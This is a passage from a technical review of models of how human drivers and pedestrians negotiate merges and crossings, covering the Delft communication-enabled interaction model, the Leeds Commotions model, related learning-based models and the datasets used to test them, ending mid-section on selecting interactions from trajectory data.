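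The researchers asked the drivers to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver departed from that speed. After a collision, both drivers had to wait 20 seconds, which was longer than a trial.

Each pair drove 11 conditions ten times, for a total of 990 trials. In every condition, the cars would have collided if both drivers had held their speed. The conditions differed in two ways:

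- The cars travelled at the same speed, 10 m/s, or one was 0.8 m/s faster.
- One car had a projected headway of 0, 2 or 4 m, meaning that its front bumper would be that far ahead at the merge point if neither driver changed speed. The cars were 4.5 m long, so even 4 m was not enough to avoid a collision.

### What the drivers did

The starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. In five of the ten conditions that gave one car some advantage, the same car went first in every collision-free trial, for all pairs of drivers. When the cars were evenly matched, each driver went first about half the time.

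In the statistical model, each extra metre of projected headway roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first. Higher speed lowered those odds. If neither car had a headway advantage, a driver who was 0.8 m/s faster would go first only about 6% of the time. This is plausible because, for both cars to reach the merge point together, the faster one has to start the approach about 4 m behind, so both drivers see the slower car in front.

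This result weakens some claims about drivers' personalities. In an earlier analysis of congested on-ramps, Wang and colleagues labelled motorway drivers "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed down for it. Siebinga and colleagues object that the starting positions could explain much of that difference. The same objection applies to a model that estimates regard for others from who yields without accounting for starting positions. In the experiment, differences between pairs affected who went first only when neither car had a clear advantage.

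The drivers also held the pedal in one position for a while and then switched quickly to another, which produced triangular patterns in graphs of their speed. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that people do not continuously recalculate the best acceleration, but many driver models assume they do. Drivers seem to find a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This seems the most natural explanation, although a driver who dislikes moving the pedal might produce similar patterns while still optimising.

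In most trials without a collision, the two drivers' first actions were compatible, as one accelerated and the other slowed down. The researchers interpret this as a shared expectation about who will go first. But each driver met the same partner 110 times, so they may also have learned that partner's habits.

The drivers in a pair did not always contribute equally to avoiding a collision. In pair 3, the left driver prevented most of the collisions and the right driver hardly changed speed. In pair 6, both drivers usually acted, but the one who would arrive behind did more. The two cars could merge in the same order with a similar gap in either case, so a model that predicts only who goes first would not capture this difference.

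### The communication-enabled interaction model

In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) simulated both drivers in each of these pairs. Their model builds on a framework they had proposed as an alternative to game theory in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023). Each simulated driver has a plan, communicates it through movement, forms a belief about the other car and perceives a risk.

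**Plan.** The driver chooses one constant acceleration for the next 6 s by minimising

$$J=\sum_t\left[(v_t-v_d)^2+a_t^2\right]$$

where $v_t$ is the driver's speed, $v_d$ the speed they want and $a_t$ the acceleration input. The formula penalises departing from the desired speed and using the pedals hard. It has no term for collisions, so a driver who perceives no danger simply holds the desired speed.

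**Communication.** As the driver carries out the plan, the other driver observes the car's position, speed and acceleration. This is implicit communication, which conveys intent through movement, without signals or gestures. The model adds random error to the perceived speed, partly because people sometimes accelerated and sometimes braked in the same condition.

**Belief.** The driver averages the other car's acceleration over the past 4 s and assumes that it will continue. This gives an expected position for every quarter of a second over the next 6 s, with a spread around it. The spread depends on the uncertainty about the other car's acceleration:

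$$\sigma_a^2=\left(\frac{a_c}{3}\right)^2+\operatorname{var}(\text{remembered accelerations})$$

Here $a_c$ is the maximum comfortable acceleration, which is 1 m/s² in the model. A car that keeps speeding up and slowing down is therefore harder to predict than a steady one.

**Perceived risk.** The model compares the driver's plan with this belief to calculate perceived risk, which is the probability that the two cars will overlap. This is simpler than the risk field because it ignores how severe a collision would be, so a gentle bump and a crash at motorway speed count as equally risky if they are equally likely.

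Each driver has an upper and a lower threshold for perceived risk. If the risk exceeds the upper threshold, the driver looks for a new acceleration that brings it below 80% of the lower threshold. If no such plan exists, the driver brakes fully when behind the other car and accelerates fully when ahead. Once the risk has stayed below the lower threshold for 1.6 s, the driver considers the conflict over and returns towards the desired speed. The driver keeps the same plan between these moments, which produces the steps in acceleration.

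The thresholds also shift slightly with the cars' relative position and speed, because the driver behind usually has more responsibility for avoiding a collision. At equal speeds, being 4 m ahead raises the upper threshold by about 0.01, which is small compared with the differences between people, whose upper thresholds ranged from 0.49 to 0.74.

### A worked case

Suppose a driver plans to hold their speed and believes that the other car will be 6 m behind them just after the merge point, with a standard deviation of 2 m. Both cars are 4.5 m long, so they overlap if their centres are less than 4.5 m apart. With a single normal distribution, the perceived risk is

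$$R=\Phi\left(\frac{4.5-6}{2}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-4.5-6}{2}\right)\approx0.23$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. If the other driver brakes and the believed separation grows to 9 m, the risk falls to about 0.01. The first driver has done nothing, but the other car's movement has changed their belief.

| Believed separation | Perceived risk |
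|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.60 |
| 6 m | 0.23 |
| 9 m | 0.01 |

The same calculation shows how one driver can make most of the adjustment. In pair 3, the left driver's upper threshold was 0.49 and the right driver's was 0.63. At a separation of 4 m, both perceive a risk of 0.60, but only the left driver acts (ignoring the small shifts in the thresholds). This driver's lower threshold is 0.058, so the new plan has to bring the risk below about 0.046, which requires a separation of roughly 7.9 m. The right driver's risk then falls too, and that driver never needs to act.

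The full model adds a second, wider normal distribution to allow for surprises such as emergency braking. This raises the risks at 6 m and 9 m to about 0.28 and 0.05.

Perceived risk in the model is the probability that the two cars will overlap if the driver keeps to the plan and the other car continues much as before, so it does not predict how the merge will end. The simulated drivers tolerate risks of around 0.5 before acting, yet they collided in only about 3% of trials, because usually at least one of the cars changes course in time.

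In this calculation, greater uncertainty about the other car's position can either raise or lower the perceived risk. Suppose the other car has been moving erratically and the standard deviation of its believed position grows from 2 m to 3.6 m. At a believed separation of 9 m, the perceived risk rises from 0.01 to about 0.11, which seems reasonable. But if the driver expects the cars to arrive at exactly the same place, the risk falls from 0.98 to 0.79, because the other car is now more likely to be somewhere else. A real driver would probably find an erratic car on a collision course at least as alarming as a steady one.

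### How the simulated pairs compared with people

Siebinga and colleagues simulated the same 990 trials, with separate thresholds for each of the 18 drivers.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 990 trials | 28 | 29 |
| Mean gap at the merge point, without collisions | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
| Complete standstills | None | A few |

The simulated drivers changed speed in steps, as people did, and the model mostly reproduced which driver in each pair changed speed to resolve the conflict. The simulated drivers' largest deviation from their initial speed was on average 0.31 m/s greater than people's. Projected headway influenced who went first much as it did for people, but relative speed had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that people may underestimate speed differences, or that a driver who is behind may prefer braking to accelerating, neither of which the model includes.

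The gaps also varied a lot around the average. In one condition, pair 3 left gaps ranging from 0 to 9 m. The model tended to overestimate the smaller average gaps and underestimate the larger ones, so its correlation with people's gaps was limited. It is better at describing how much room drivers generally leave than how much a particular pair will leave.

The standstills came from misunderstandings. In one condition, the simulated left driver of pair 1 first accelerated, then changed strategy and braked. By then, the right driver had begun braking in response to the acceleration. Because both cars were slowing down, the left driver could avoid a collision only by stopping completely, which happened in two of ten trials. Human drivers misunderstood each other too, but they either collided or recovered with a smaller change of speed. The model may be missing something that people use to break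 a deadlock, though the researchers say the cause needs more investigation.

### Does the fit reveal the mechanism?

The model reproduces pedal use, gaps and the order of merging. Siebinga and colleagues therefore consider it likely that people, like the model, form beliefs from the other car's movement and replan when risk becomes too high. Matching all three is harder than matching one, because a model that gets the order right could still produce absurd gaps or accelerations.

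The way they fitted the thresholds gives the argument some further support. For each trial, they measured how much a driver's speed had changed after 1 s and searched for thresholds that made the model produce the same change against a car at constant speed. They then combined the results into one pair of thresholds per driver. The fitting did not directly use the final gap or the order of merging, so the model could have got these wrong.

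But the outcome could often be predicted from that first second, because most pairs began with compatible actions and the driver who accelerated at the start usually went first. If someone hardly changed speed in the first second of their trials, the fitting would tend to give them a high upper threshold, and the simulated driver would then also do little. The threshold can therefore describe a passive driver without showing that they are passive because they tolerate more risk.

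Another plausible explanation is that the right driver in pair 3, who kept the same partner throughout, learned that the left driver would always solve the problem. The model's drivers have no memory of earlier trials, so the fitting would have to represent this trust as a high risk threshold. Pairing the same people with different partners would help separate the two explanations. If a driver's threshold changed with the partner, it would not be a purely personal tolerance for risk.

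The stepwise accelerations are even weaker evidence, because the model can produce little else. Siebinga (2024) explains in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* that the experiment inspired changes to an earlier version of the model, including constant accelerations between decisions. The same trials therefore informed the model's design and were also used to fit and test it.

The model is also flexible, with 36 individual thresholds, six fitted numbers for how the thresholds shift, and ten parameters that the researchers chose by hand. They tuned three of the ten to the human data, including two that control random error. The close match in collisions (29 and 28) may therefore be partly due to this tuning, although the researchers report that the model is robust to changes in the ten parameters.

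The results show that belief and risk thresholds are enough to reproduce most of what people did in this task, but not that people use such thresholds, since another mechanism might do equally well. A stronger test would fit the thresholds to some conditions and predict behaviour in the rest, then give a game-theoretic model the same task.

### Extensions to steering and motorway traffic

*Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework* (Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov, 2025) added steering, a 300 m merge lane and right of way for the motorway driver. It represented right of way by giving the merging driver a slightly lower risk threshold. The motorway car began at 100 km/h, 20 to 40 m behind a merging car that was 20 to 40 km/h slower.

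In more than 700 of 900 simulations, the motorway driver held their speed. When the merging driver pulled in behind them, the safety margin was small at first and then increased, as it does in real merges. The researchers had not programmed this in.

They did not formally fit this version to data and compared its decisions only qualitatively with an earlier driving-simulator study. In the model, as in the human data, the merging driver went first more often when the initial gap was larger and less often when the speed difference was larger. But the proportions differed substantially in three of the nine conditions, and speed again had a weaker effect than for people. The human study had also recorded one-off decisions by the merging driver, without a second person who could respond.

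The results were extremely sensitive to the amount of error in the simulated drivers' observations. Too little error made the outcomes too uniform, and too much caused an unrealistic number of collisions. This sensitivity is another reason to treat a matching collision count as weak evidence for the model.

Siebinga and colleagues say that suitable recordings of one-on-one motorway merges are lacking. The closest test on real traffic is in a master's thesis about voluntary lane changes, *Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions* (De Roodt, 2025). De Roodt extended the model to several cars and compared it with drone recordings of German motorways. He selected 300 similar situations for each of two scenarios and simulated each one ten times.

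| Situation | People who changed lanes | Simulated drivers who changed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead much slower | 36.0% | 36.2% |
| Vehicle ahead slightly slower | 15.0% | 22.4% |

In the first situation, the model also changed lanes in about 80% of cases where the real driver did, and stayed in lane in about 88% of cases where the real driver stayed. This is encouraging, but it only partly tests perceived risk, because De Roodt had added a separate rule, tuned beforehand, that makes drivers change lanes once they have accumulated enough evidence that the next lane is faster. The full model has 24 parameters, ten of them tuned.

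The driver approaching from behind in the faster lane provides a better test of the belief module. In the recordings, this driver often began to slow soon after the other car started to move across. The simulated driver typically waited until the car had almost reached the lane marking, and changed speed less. De Roodt attributes this to the model forming its beliefs by projecting a car's current movement forward. People can recognise a lane change earlier, from a slight drift or an indicator light.

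So the model's account of communication is fairly limited. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated drivers do not infer what the other driver wants. The simulated drivers also never move in order to communicate, although the original framework allows for this, for example when a driver slows down purely to signal that the other should go first. In contrast, the lane-change model in *Pride and Prejudice* rewards communication directly. In one recorded example, the version with these rewards slowed down and prepared to change lanes, much as the human driver did, while the version without them stayed in lane and accelerated.

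## Reading the other road user's intentions: a combined psychological model

In psychology, theory of mind is a person's estimate of what another person intends, wants or believes. The simulated drivers in Siebinga's merging model have no theory of mind, because they only project the other car's movement forward. *Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which each road user also considers what would suit the other. The model, called Commotions after the project that produced it, simulates one driver and one pedestrian whose straight paths cross.

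### Five behaviours at a crossing

Markkula and colleagues started with five behaviours that earlier studies had observed in real traffic, and looked for the simplest model that could produce as many of them as possible. Modellers usually start instead by fitting a model to a dataset.

| Behaviour | What happens |
|---|---|
| Priority assertion | A driver who isn't going to give way speeds up |
| Short-stopping | A driver who is giving way brakes harder than necessary and stops well before the crossing |
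| Yield acceptance hesitation | A pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is giving way |
| Gap acceptance hesitation | A pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that isn't giving way |
| Early yield acceptance | A pedestrian starts to cross before a yielding car has stopped |

Priority assertion and short-stopping look like implicit communication. Short-stopping is slower and less comfortable for the driver, so it makes sense mainly if the driver expects the pedestrian to react to it.

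### The value of an action

At each time step, a simulated driver considers several changes in acceleration, including no change, and a simulated pedestrian does the same with walking speed. The value of an action $a$ is

$$V_a=\sum_b P_{b|a}\,V_{a|b}$$

Here $b$ is what the other person does, either pass first or pass second. $V_{a|b}$ is how good action $a$ would be given $b$, and $P_{b|a}$ is the estimated probability of $b$ if the road user takes action $a$.

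The values are based on a reward for each moment of the journey:

$$K=k_g v-k_v v^2-k_a\dot{v}^2$$

where $v$ is speed and $\dot{v}$ is acceleration. The constant $k_g$ rewards progress, while $k_v$ and $k_a$ penalise the effort and discomfort of moving fast and of changing speed. With nobody else around, the best speed is $k_g/2k_v$.

In the simplest version of the model, a road user looks only half a second ahead, and the model subtracts penalties for being on a collision course and for breaking a priority rule. In the final version, the road user adds up the reward over the whole future:

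$$u=\max_{\Omega}\left[\int_0^{\infty}\delta(t)\,K_{\Omega}(t)\,dt-R_{\Omega}\right]$$

$\Omega$ is the order in which the two road users pass, $K_\Omega(t)$ is the reward $t$ seconds from now under that order, and $\delta(t)$ discounts later rewards. $R_\Omega$ is the penalty for breaking a priority rule. The model then maps $u$ to the range from −1 to 1 to give $V_{a|b}$. This version needs no separate collision penalty, because road users consider only futures in which one of them gets safely out of the way before the other arrives.

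The road user changes speed only once the accumulated value of the best action exceeds the value of carrying on by a set amount. This is a form of evidence accumulation.

These equations can lead to short-stopping. In an invented example, a driver is already braking enough to stop at a zebra crossing and considers braking harder.

| Driver's action | Value if the pedestrian crosses | Value if the pedestrian waits | Probability of crossing | Overall value |
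|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps braking as now | 0.50 | −0.40 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Brakes harder | 0.45 | −0.50 | 80% | 0.26 |

Braking harder leaves the driver worse off whether or not the pedestrian crosses. The driver still brakes harder because this makes the pedestrian more likely to cross, and the worst outcome is stopping for someone who then doesn't move. If the driver thought the probability of crossing was 50% whether or not they braked harder, braking harder would have a value of −0.025 and the driver would not short-stop. Markkula and colleagues call an estimate "action-sensitive" when it accounts for the effect of one's own action on the other person.

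### Inferring what the other person will do

The probability of each behaviour depends on the evidence for it, $A_{b|a}$:

$$P_{b|a}=\frac{e^{A_{b|a}}}{\sum_{b'}e^{A_{b'|a}}},\qquad A_{b|a}=\beta_V A^{V}_{b|a}+A^{O}_{b}$$

The first kind of evidence, $A^V$, is how much the pedestrian would gain from doing $b$. The driver calculates it in much the same way as their own values, but from the pedestrian's position. The second kind, $A^O$, is based on how the pedestrian has been moving. The parameter $\beta_V$ sets the weight of $A^V$ relative to $A^O$.

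Adding the two inside an exponential is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the formula works like Bayes' rule. The prior probability comes from what would be rational for the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's movement updates it. Suppose crossing first is worth 0.5 to the pedestrian and waiting is worth 0.1, with $\beta_V=3$. The odds of crossing are then $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. If the pedestrian then slows down in a way that is five times as likely for someone who means to wait as for someone who means to cross, the odds fall to about 0.66 to 1 and the probability to 40%.

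The evidence from movement builds up as

$$A^{O}_{b}(k)=\left(1-\frac{\Delta t}{T_f}\right)A^{O}_{b}(k-1)+\frac{\Delta t}{T_1}\ln p(x_k\mid x_{k-1},b)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $p(x_k\mid x_{k-1},b)$ is how likely the latest perceived position is if the other person is doing $b$. $T_f$ sets how quickly old evidence fades, and $T_1$ is how long a person takes to absorb one piece of evidence. Together, they stop a run of similar readings from counting as independent evidence. If $T_1$ is 0.5 s, five readings taken 0.1 s apart count as one piece of evidence. If $T_f$ is 2 s, a steady movement never counts for more than four pieces, however long it lasts.

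However, the final model doesn't use $A^O$. Markkula and colleagues tested versions with and without it, and in the simplest successful version, each simulated road user infers the other's intentions only from what would be rational for the other to do. The pedestrian's position and speed still matter, because they affect whether it suits the pedestrian to pass first or second. But someone standing at a zebra crossing reading a phone would also gain from crossing in front of a yielding car, so the simulated driver would probably keep expecting them to step out.

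### Which assumptions produce which behaviours

Markkula and colleagues first compared 36 versions of the model, all without random error. The most complex had five adjustable parameters, and trying ten values of each gave 100,000 combinations. For each combination, they simulated situations in which people show the five behaviours, with one road user following the model and the other a fixed script.

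| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Payoff half a second ahead | Pedestrians hesitate before a yielding car and start crossing before it stops, often far too early. The other three behaviours don't appear |
| Theory of mind added | Some versions hesitate before a gap. None asserts priority or short-stops |
| Long-term value with action-sensitive theory of mind | Drivers short-stop and weakly assert priority. Both behaviours in front of a yielding car remain, but hesitation before a gap is missing |
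| Error in perception added | Hesitation before a gap appears |

Theory of mind did not produce short-stopping on its own because half a second is too short for a driver to see harder braking affect what the pedestrian would gain from crossing. The driver therefore has no reason to brake harder. Over a longer period, the pedestrian clearly benefits from the extra room.

Extra parameters alone don't explain the result, because the short-sighted versions with theory of mind also had them and still never short-stopped or asserted priority. Trying 30 values of each parameter instead of ten didn't change this. Within this family of models, looking further ahead seems necessary.

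### How perceptual error leads to hesitation

Adding random error to what the pedestrian sees produced hesitation. When the error was in the values themselves, the pedestrian's speed varied up and down with no tendency to slow for the car.

Errors in judging distance can be large. A car 54 m away appears about 0.03 radians below the horizon to a pedestrian whose eyes are 1.6 m above the road. Overestimating that angle by 0.02 radians can make the car look only 32 m away. At 30 mph, it would then seem 2.4 s away instead of 4 s.

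The reward formula shows why such errors make a pedestrian cautious even if they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose a pedestrian has to walk 5.6 m to clear the car's path, which takes 4 s at a comfortable 1.4 m/s. With $k_v$ set to 1 and the penalty for changing speed left out, walking at speed $v$ lowers the reward by $(v-1.4)^2$ relative to walking comfortably. The car will arrive in 4 s, but the pedestrian may misjudge this by 1.5 s either way.

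| Believed arrival time | Walking speed needed to cross first | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 s | 1.4 m/s | 0 |
| 4.0 s | 1.4 m/s | 0 |
| 2.5 s | 2.24 m/s | 0.71 |

Thinking that the car is further away brings no benefit, because the pedestrian was already comfortable, but thinking that it is closer means having to run. If both errors are equally likely, crossing first carries an average penalty of 0.35. If the penalty for waiting is 0.2, a pedestrian with perfect eyesight crosses and one with imperfect eyesight slows down. When the car is 8 s away, the same errors carry no penalty and neither pedestrian hesitates.

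At each time step, the model draws one plausible position and speed for the car and uses them to value the simulated pedestrian's options. It approximates this average by accumulating those values over many draws. As a result, the simulated pedestrians seem to fear tight gaps, although the model has no variable for emotion. The same process makes those who do cross walk faster than they need to, as real pedestrians do.

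### Two experiments with people

Markkula and colleagues then combined the successful assumptions into 24 more complex versions. In 23 of these, the simulated road users hesitated before a gap and avoided collisions when the model controlled both of them. They used an experiment with 60 pedestrians to choose between the versions. Each participant stood in a room with a virtual road projected onto three walls and the floor, watched two cars approach, and crossed between them if it felt comfortable. The cars drove at 25, 30 or 35 mph, 2 to 5 s apart. In half of the trials, the second car braked steadily and stopped 2.5 m before the crossing point.

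Across 7,200 trials, people's crossing times had two peaks when the car braked, because some people crossed early, in the gap, and others waited until the car had almost stopped. Only model versions with both evidence accumulation and Bayesian perception reproduced both peaks. In Bayesian perception, the road user combines successive noisy glimpses into a best estimate. The researchers chose the simplest of these versions as the final model, so its match to the two peaks is not an independent test, although they didn't adjust any parameters to fit the crossing times.

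The second experiment, which was the independent test, connected the pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator so that 32 pairs of people, each a driver and a pedestrian, could meet in the same virtual street. The pedestrian stood behind an obstruction and stepped up to the kerb on hearing a tone, which sounded when the car was 3 to 7 s away. Half the trials had a zebra crossing. Both people were told to imagine that they were late for a meeting, so that neither would simply wait for the other.

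The pairs completed 1,280 encounters. Who went first depended on how far away the car was and on whether there was a zebra crossing, and the model predicted both effects well without being fitted to these outcomes. The only adjustment based on the experiment was to start the simulations with the car 1 s closer, to allow for the time people took to respond to the tone and reach a point where they could see the car.

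This is a success, since many driver models have never been tested on data that wasn't used to build them. But who goes first is a fairly coarse outcome, and a much simpler rule based on the time gap and the right of way could probably predict it too if fitted to the data. The experiment therefore supports the model as a whole but doesn't show that each of its parts is necessary.

The simulated people in these tests also did not necessarily show all five behaviours. To get a varied population, the researchers kept parameter settings that had produced at least three of them in the tests without random error. They also removed simulated people who got stuck. In some encounters, one or both road users stopped and never moved again, even when the way was clear. The researchers attribute this mainly to how they modelled the accumulation of value. This is a problem for developers who want to use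 the model to populate a simulated street, because a pedestrian who never crosses after the vehicle under test has yielded would hold it up for no reason a real pedestrian would have.

### Do people use all of these mechanisms?

In the University of Leeds press release *Lack of simulations hampering driverless vehicle revolution*, Markkula said the findings suggest that everyday behaviour on the road relies on several complex mental mechanisms. In the paper, he and his colleagues are more cautious, accepting that an entirely different theory might explain the same data just as well or better. People might, for example, learn the value of an action directly without predicting what happens next, or follow rules that link what they see to what they do. Markkula and colleagues argue, however, that such rules would have to be highly complex to cover all five behaviours.

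The study's own results give another reason for caution. Hesitation before a gap appeared in some short-sighted models because the pedestrian was unsure what the driver would do, and in the final model because the pedestrian couldn't see exactly where the car was. Seeing a pedestrian slow down therefore does not show which mechanism caused it. The claim that only the full model shows all five behaviours applies to the versions tested, and is much weaker evidence about people.

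Newer models produce some of the same behaviour without a separate step for inferring intentions. Their simulated road users have human limits on perception or movement, and learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) applies this idea to simulated pedestrians with noisy vision.

Markkula's group has since extended it to both road users in an encounter. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, trained a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian together and compared them with 34 encounters recorded at a zebra crossing in Leeds. With realistic limits on eyesight and movement, the simulated pedestrians slowed before crossing and the drivers often yielded. The average position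 error was 2.87 m, compared with 5.17 m without those limits. But in recorded encounters where the car had gone first, the simulated pedestrian usually went first.

The study weakens the case that hesitation requires an explicit estimate of the other person's intentions, but it does not show that people manage without theory of mind. The simulated driver and pedestrian practised against each other many times, so each probably learned how the other tends to respond. The reward also penalised drivers for failing to yield, which explains some of the yielding.

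A simulated pedestrian that learns alone can also hesitate. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated pedestrian imperfect vision, delayed reactions and the ability to stop, walk, run or step back. Like people, it hesitated more in dense traffic and set off sooner when a yielding car stopped 8 m from the crossing instead of 4 m. It learned this even though the cars in training had no programmed tendency to yield. The model does not infer intent, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. The simulated pedestrian was also hit in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings, far more often than real people are.

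Neither of these studies tested priority assertion or short-stopping, so the case for theory of mind rests mainly on those two driver behaviours. The Commotions model reproduces priority assertion only weakly, because its drivers speed up much less than real drivers do when they refuse to give way. Markkula and colleagues suggest that minor changes to the equations might correct this. They also suggest that some drivers speed up partly out of consideration, to shorten the pedestrian's wait. The model could represent this if it included social value orientation.

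That leaves short-stopping as the best evidence, but a driver may simply have learned that people cross sooner when the car stops further back, without working out what any particular pedestrian wants. Varying whether the pedestrian is looking at the car could separate the two explanations. A driver who brakes hard as a signal should do so less for someone facing away, while a driver acting out of habit should brake the same either way. The model would need an extra variable to predict a difference, because it gives its drivers the pedestrian's position and speed, but not gaze direction.

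### Encounters between two drivers

Markkula and colleagues point out that similar behaviours occur between drivers. A motorway driver who closes the gap on a merging car is asserting priority, and one who drops back early and obviously is doing something like short-stopping. The value equations could describe both, because they don't require either person to be a pedestrian.

In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) applied the model to drivers turning left across oncoming traffic, entering a roundabout and crossing a priority road. They compared an interactive version, in which both drivers followed the model, with one in which only the driver who had to give way followed it and the driver with right of way held a constant speed.

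The interactive version had little advantage over the simpler one, and in most of the 88 comparisons the two did not differ significantly. For the most unusual decisions, in which drivers accepted very short gaps or rejected very long ones, the simpler version was better in 22% of comparisons and the interactive one in 7%. For ordinary decisions, the simpler version was better in 2% and the interactive one in 7%.

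This suggests that accounting for the reactions of a driver with right of way adds little to a prediction at these junctions, perhaps because such drivers mostly hold their speed. Their reactions are more likely to matter at a busy slip road, where motorway drivers often speed up or make room. The result isn't evidence against theory of mind itself, because the driver who had to give way used it in both versions.

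A merge also differs from a crossing in ways the model doesn't yet cover. It includes only two road users, so it leaves out the lorry behind the motorway driver that makes braking risky. It also assumes that the conflict ends once one person has cleared the shared space. After a merge, the two cars stay in the same lane, and the second driver may follow the first too closely. Schumann and colleagues add that the approach suits only situations with a few distinct outcomes, because the model has to work out and value each possible future separately.

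## Data for testing models of driver interaction

To test a model of the slip-road merge, a researcher would ideally know how both cars moved and what each driver was looking at, expecting and feeling. The researcher would also want to repeat the encounter many times, with drivers who faced a real risk of crashing. None of the usual data sources offers all of this. Film of real traffic shows how both cars moved when the risk was real, but not where the drivers looked or what they expected and felt. In a simulator, researchers can repeat a merge and track a driver's eyes, but the driver is in no danger of being hurt in a crash.

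### Traffic filmed from above

Cameras on tall buildings and drones can record every vehicle on a stretch of road. The US Department of Transportation recorded the oldest widely used dataset, NGSIM, in 2005 and 2006. Its two California motorway sites provide only 90 minutes of traffic. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports that the raw trajectories also include collisions that never happened and physically impossible accelerations.

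Krajewski and colleagues flew a drone beside German motorways, where drivers would hardly notice it. Their highD dataset covers 110,000 vehicles, but each is typically in view for 13.6 s. A later German dataset, exiD, covers motorway entries and exits. *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (2023) recommends exiD for studying merges, partly because it includes detailed maps of the merging areas.

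Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) filmed busy roundabouts, junctions and merges in four countries for the *INTERACTION Dataset*, often at rush hour, to record traffic conflicts. The recordings include near-collisions and one slight collision.

### Recordings from vehicles

Automated vehicles record the traffic around them with their sensors. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which consists of 20-second clips. Argoverse 2 and nuPlan are similar collections. Sensors on a vehicle can miss a car hidden behind a lorry, so a driver in the recording may seem to brake for no reason.

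Other researchers have put sensors in ordinary people's cars. In the largest study, SHRP2, over 3,000 volunteers in the United States drove with radar and several cameras, one pointed at the driver. The recordings provide some evidence of the volunteers' attention in real traffic, but the drivers they interact with appear only as vehicles on the radar and video.

SHRP2 includes about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes, according to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024). Researchers have reconstructed vehicle paths for many of these events and for events in the smaller 100-Car study. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) uses both sets of reconstructions. Official records cover far more crashes but usually contain no continuous recording. *Ozone* (2026) reconstructs the vehicles' motion from such records. These reconstructions can show how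 a crash might have unfolded but not what either driver had noticed.

### Simulators with one driver or two

In a single-driver simulator, every participant can face the same situation. *InterSim* (2026) describes such a simulator, in which a person and an automated driver can take turns controlling the same car in the same scenario. Researchers can also freely add sensors, such as the eye-tracking glasses and in-cabin cameras in *When Context Dominates* (2026).

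When an experiment tests one driver at a time, the other car has to follow a program. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 50 New York drivers met automated cars at a virtual junction. Each automated car matched the driver's speed so that both would arrive at about the same time, and one type never yielded. This method works well for studying how people respond to a particular style of driving, but it doesn't record two people responding to each other.

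In a coupled simulator, such as those used in the merging experiment at Delft and the driver-pedestrian experiment at Leeds, both road users are real people. StrangeLand is another coupled simulator, in which two drivers wear virtual-reality headsets. Timed traffic lights before a junction make the drivers more likely to meet there. The simulator records their pedal use, steering, and hand and head movements (*Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression*, 2025).

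Coupled simulators also let researchers replace one of the people with a driver model. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) reports such a test for cut-ins, and describes the same test as almost impossible on real roads because of its cost and the risk of accidents. When two people drive, however, researchers can repeat only the starting conditions, because the second person may behave differently each time. A scripted car is therefore better for measuring one driver's response, while a coupled simulator is better for studying how two people settle a conflict.

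| Data | Place and year | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, motorway sites | California, 2005–06 | 90 min | Driver state, reliable accelerations |
| highD | Near Cologne, 2017–18 | 16.5 h, 110,000 vehicles | Driver state, night, bad weather |
| exiD | Seven German motorway sites, 2021 | Over 16 h, 69,172 vehicles | Driver state, other countries |
| INTERACTION | US, China, Germany and Bulgaria, published 2019 | 16.5 h, 40,000 vehicles | Driver state, a typical mix of traffic |
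| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities, published 2021 | 574 h | Driver state, anything beyond 20 s |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities, published 2023 | 250,000 scenarios | Driver state, hidden vehicles |
| nuPlan | Three US cities and Singapore, 2021–24 | 1,282 h | Driver state, hidden vehicles |
| SHRP2 | US, 2010–12 | Over 3,000 drivers, 113 million km | The other driver's state, a full view of traffic |
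| 100-Car | US, published 2006 | 100 cars, 3.2 million km | The other driver's state, a full view of traffic |
| Coupled merging experiment | Delft, published 2023 | 18 drivers, 990 merges | Gaze, steering, real danger |
| UD-FSG (driver's face, gaze and road ahead) | Published 2026 | 35 drivers, 373,488 image pairs | The other driver's state, repeatable encounters |

### Finding interactions in raw trajectories

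Most recorded driving involves no interaction. *InterHub* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3% of scenarios in four large datasets contained an interaction between two vehicles, and about 1% contained an interaction among several. Researchers therefore need a rule for selecting interactions, and the choice of rule affects what a test can show.

Zhan and colleagues use the time each car needs to reach the point where the paths meet. For two cars at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from that point, with speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, they look for the smallest difference during the encounter:

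$$\Delta T=\min_t\left|\frac{d_1(t)}{v_1(t)}-\frac{d_2(t)}{v_2(t)}\right|$$

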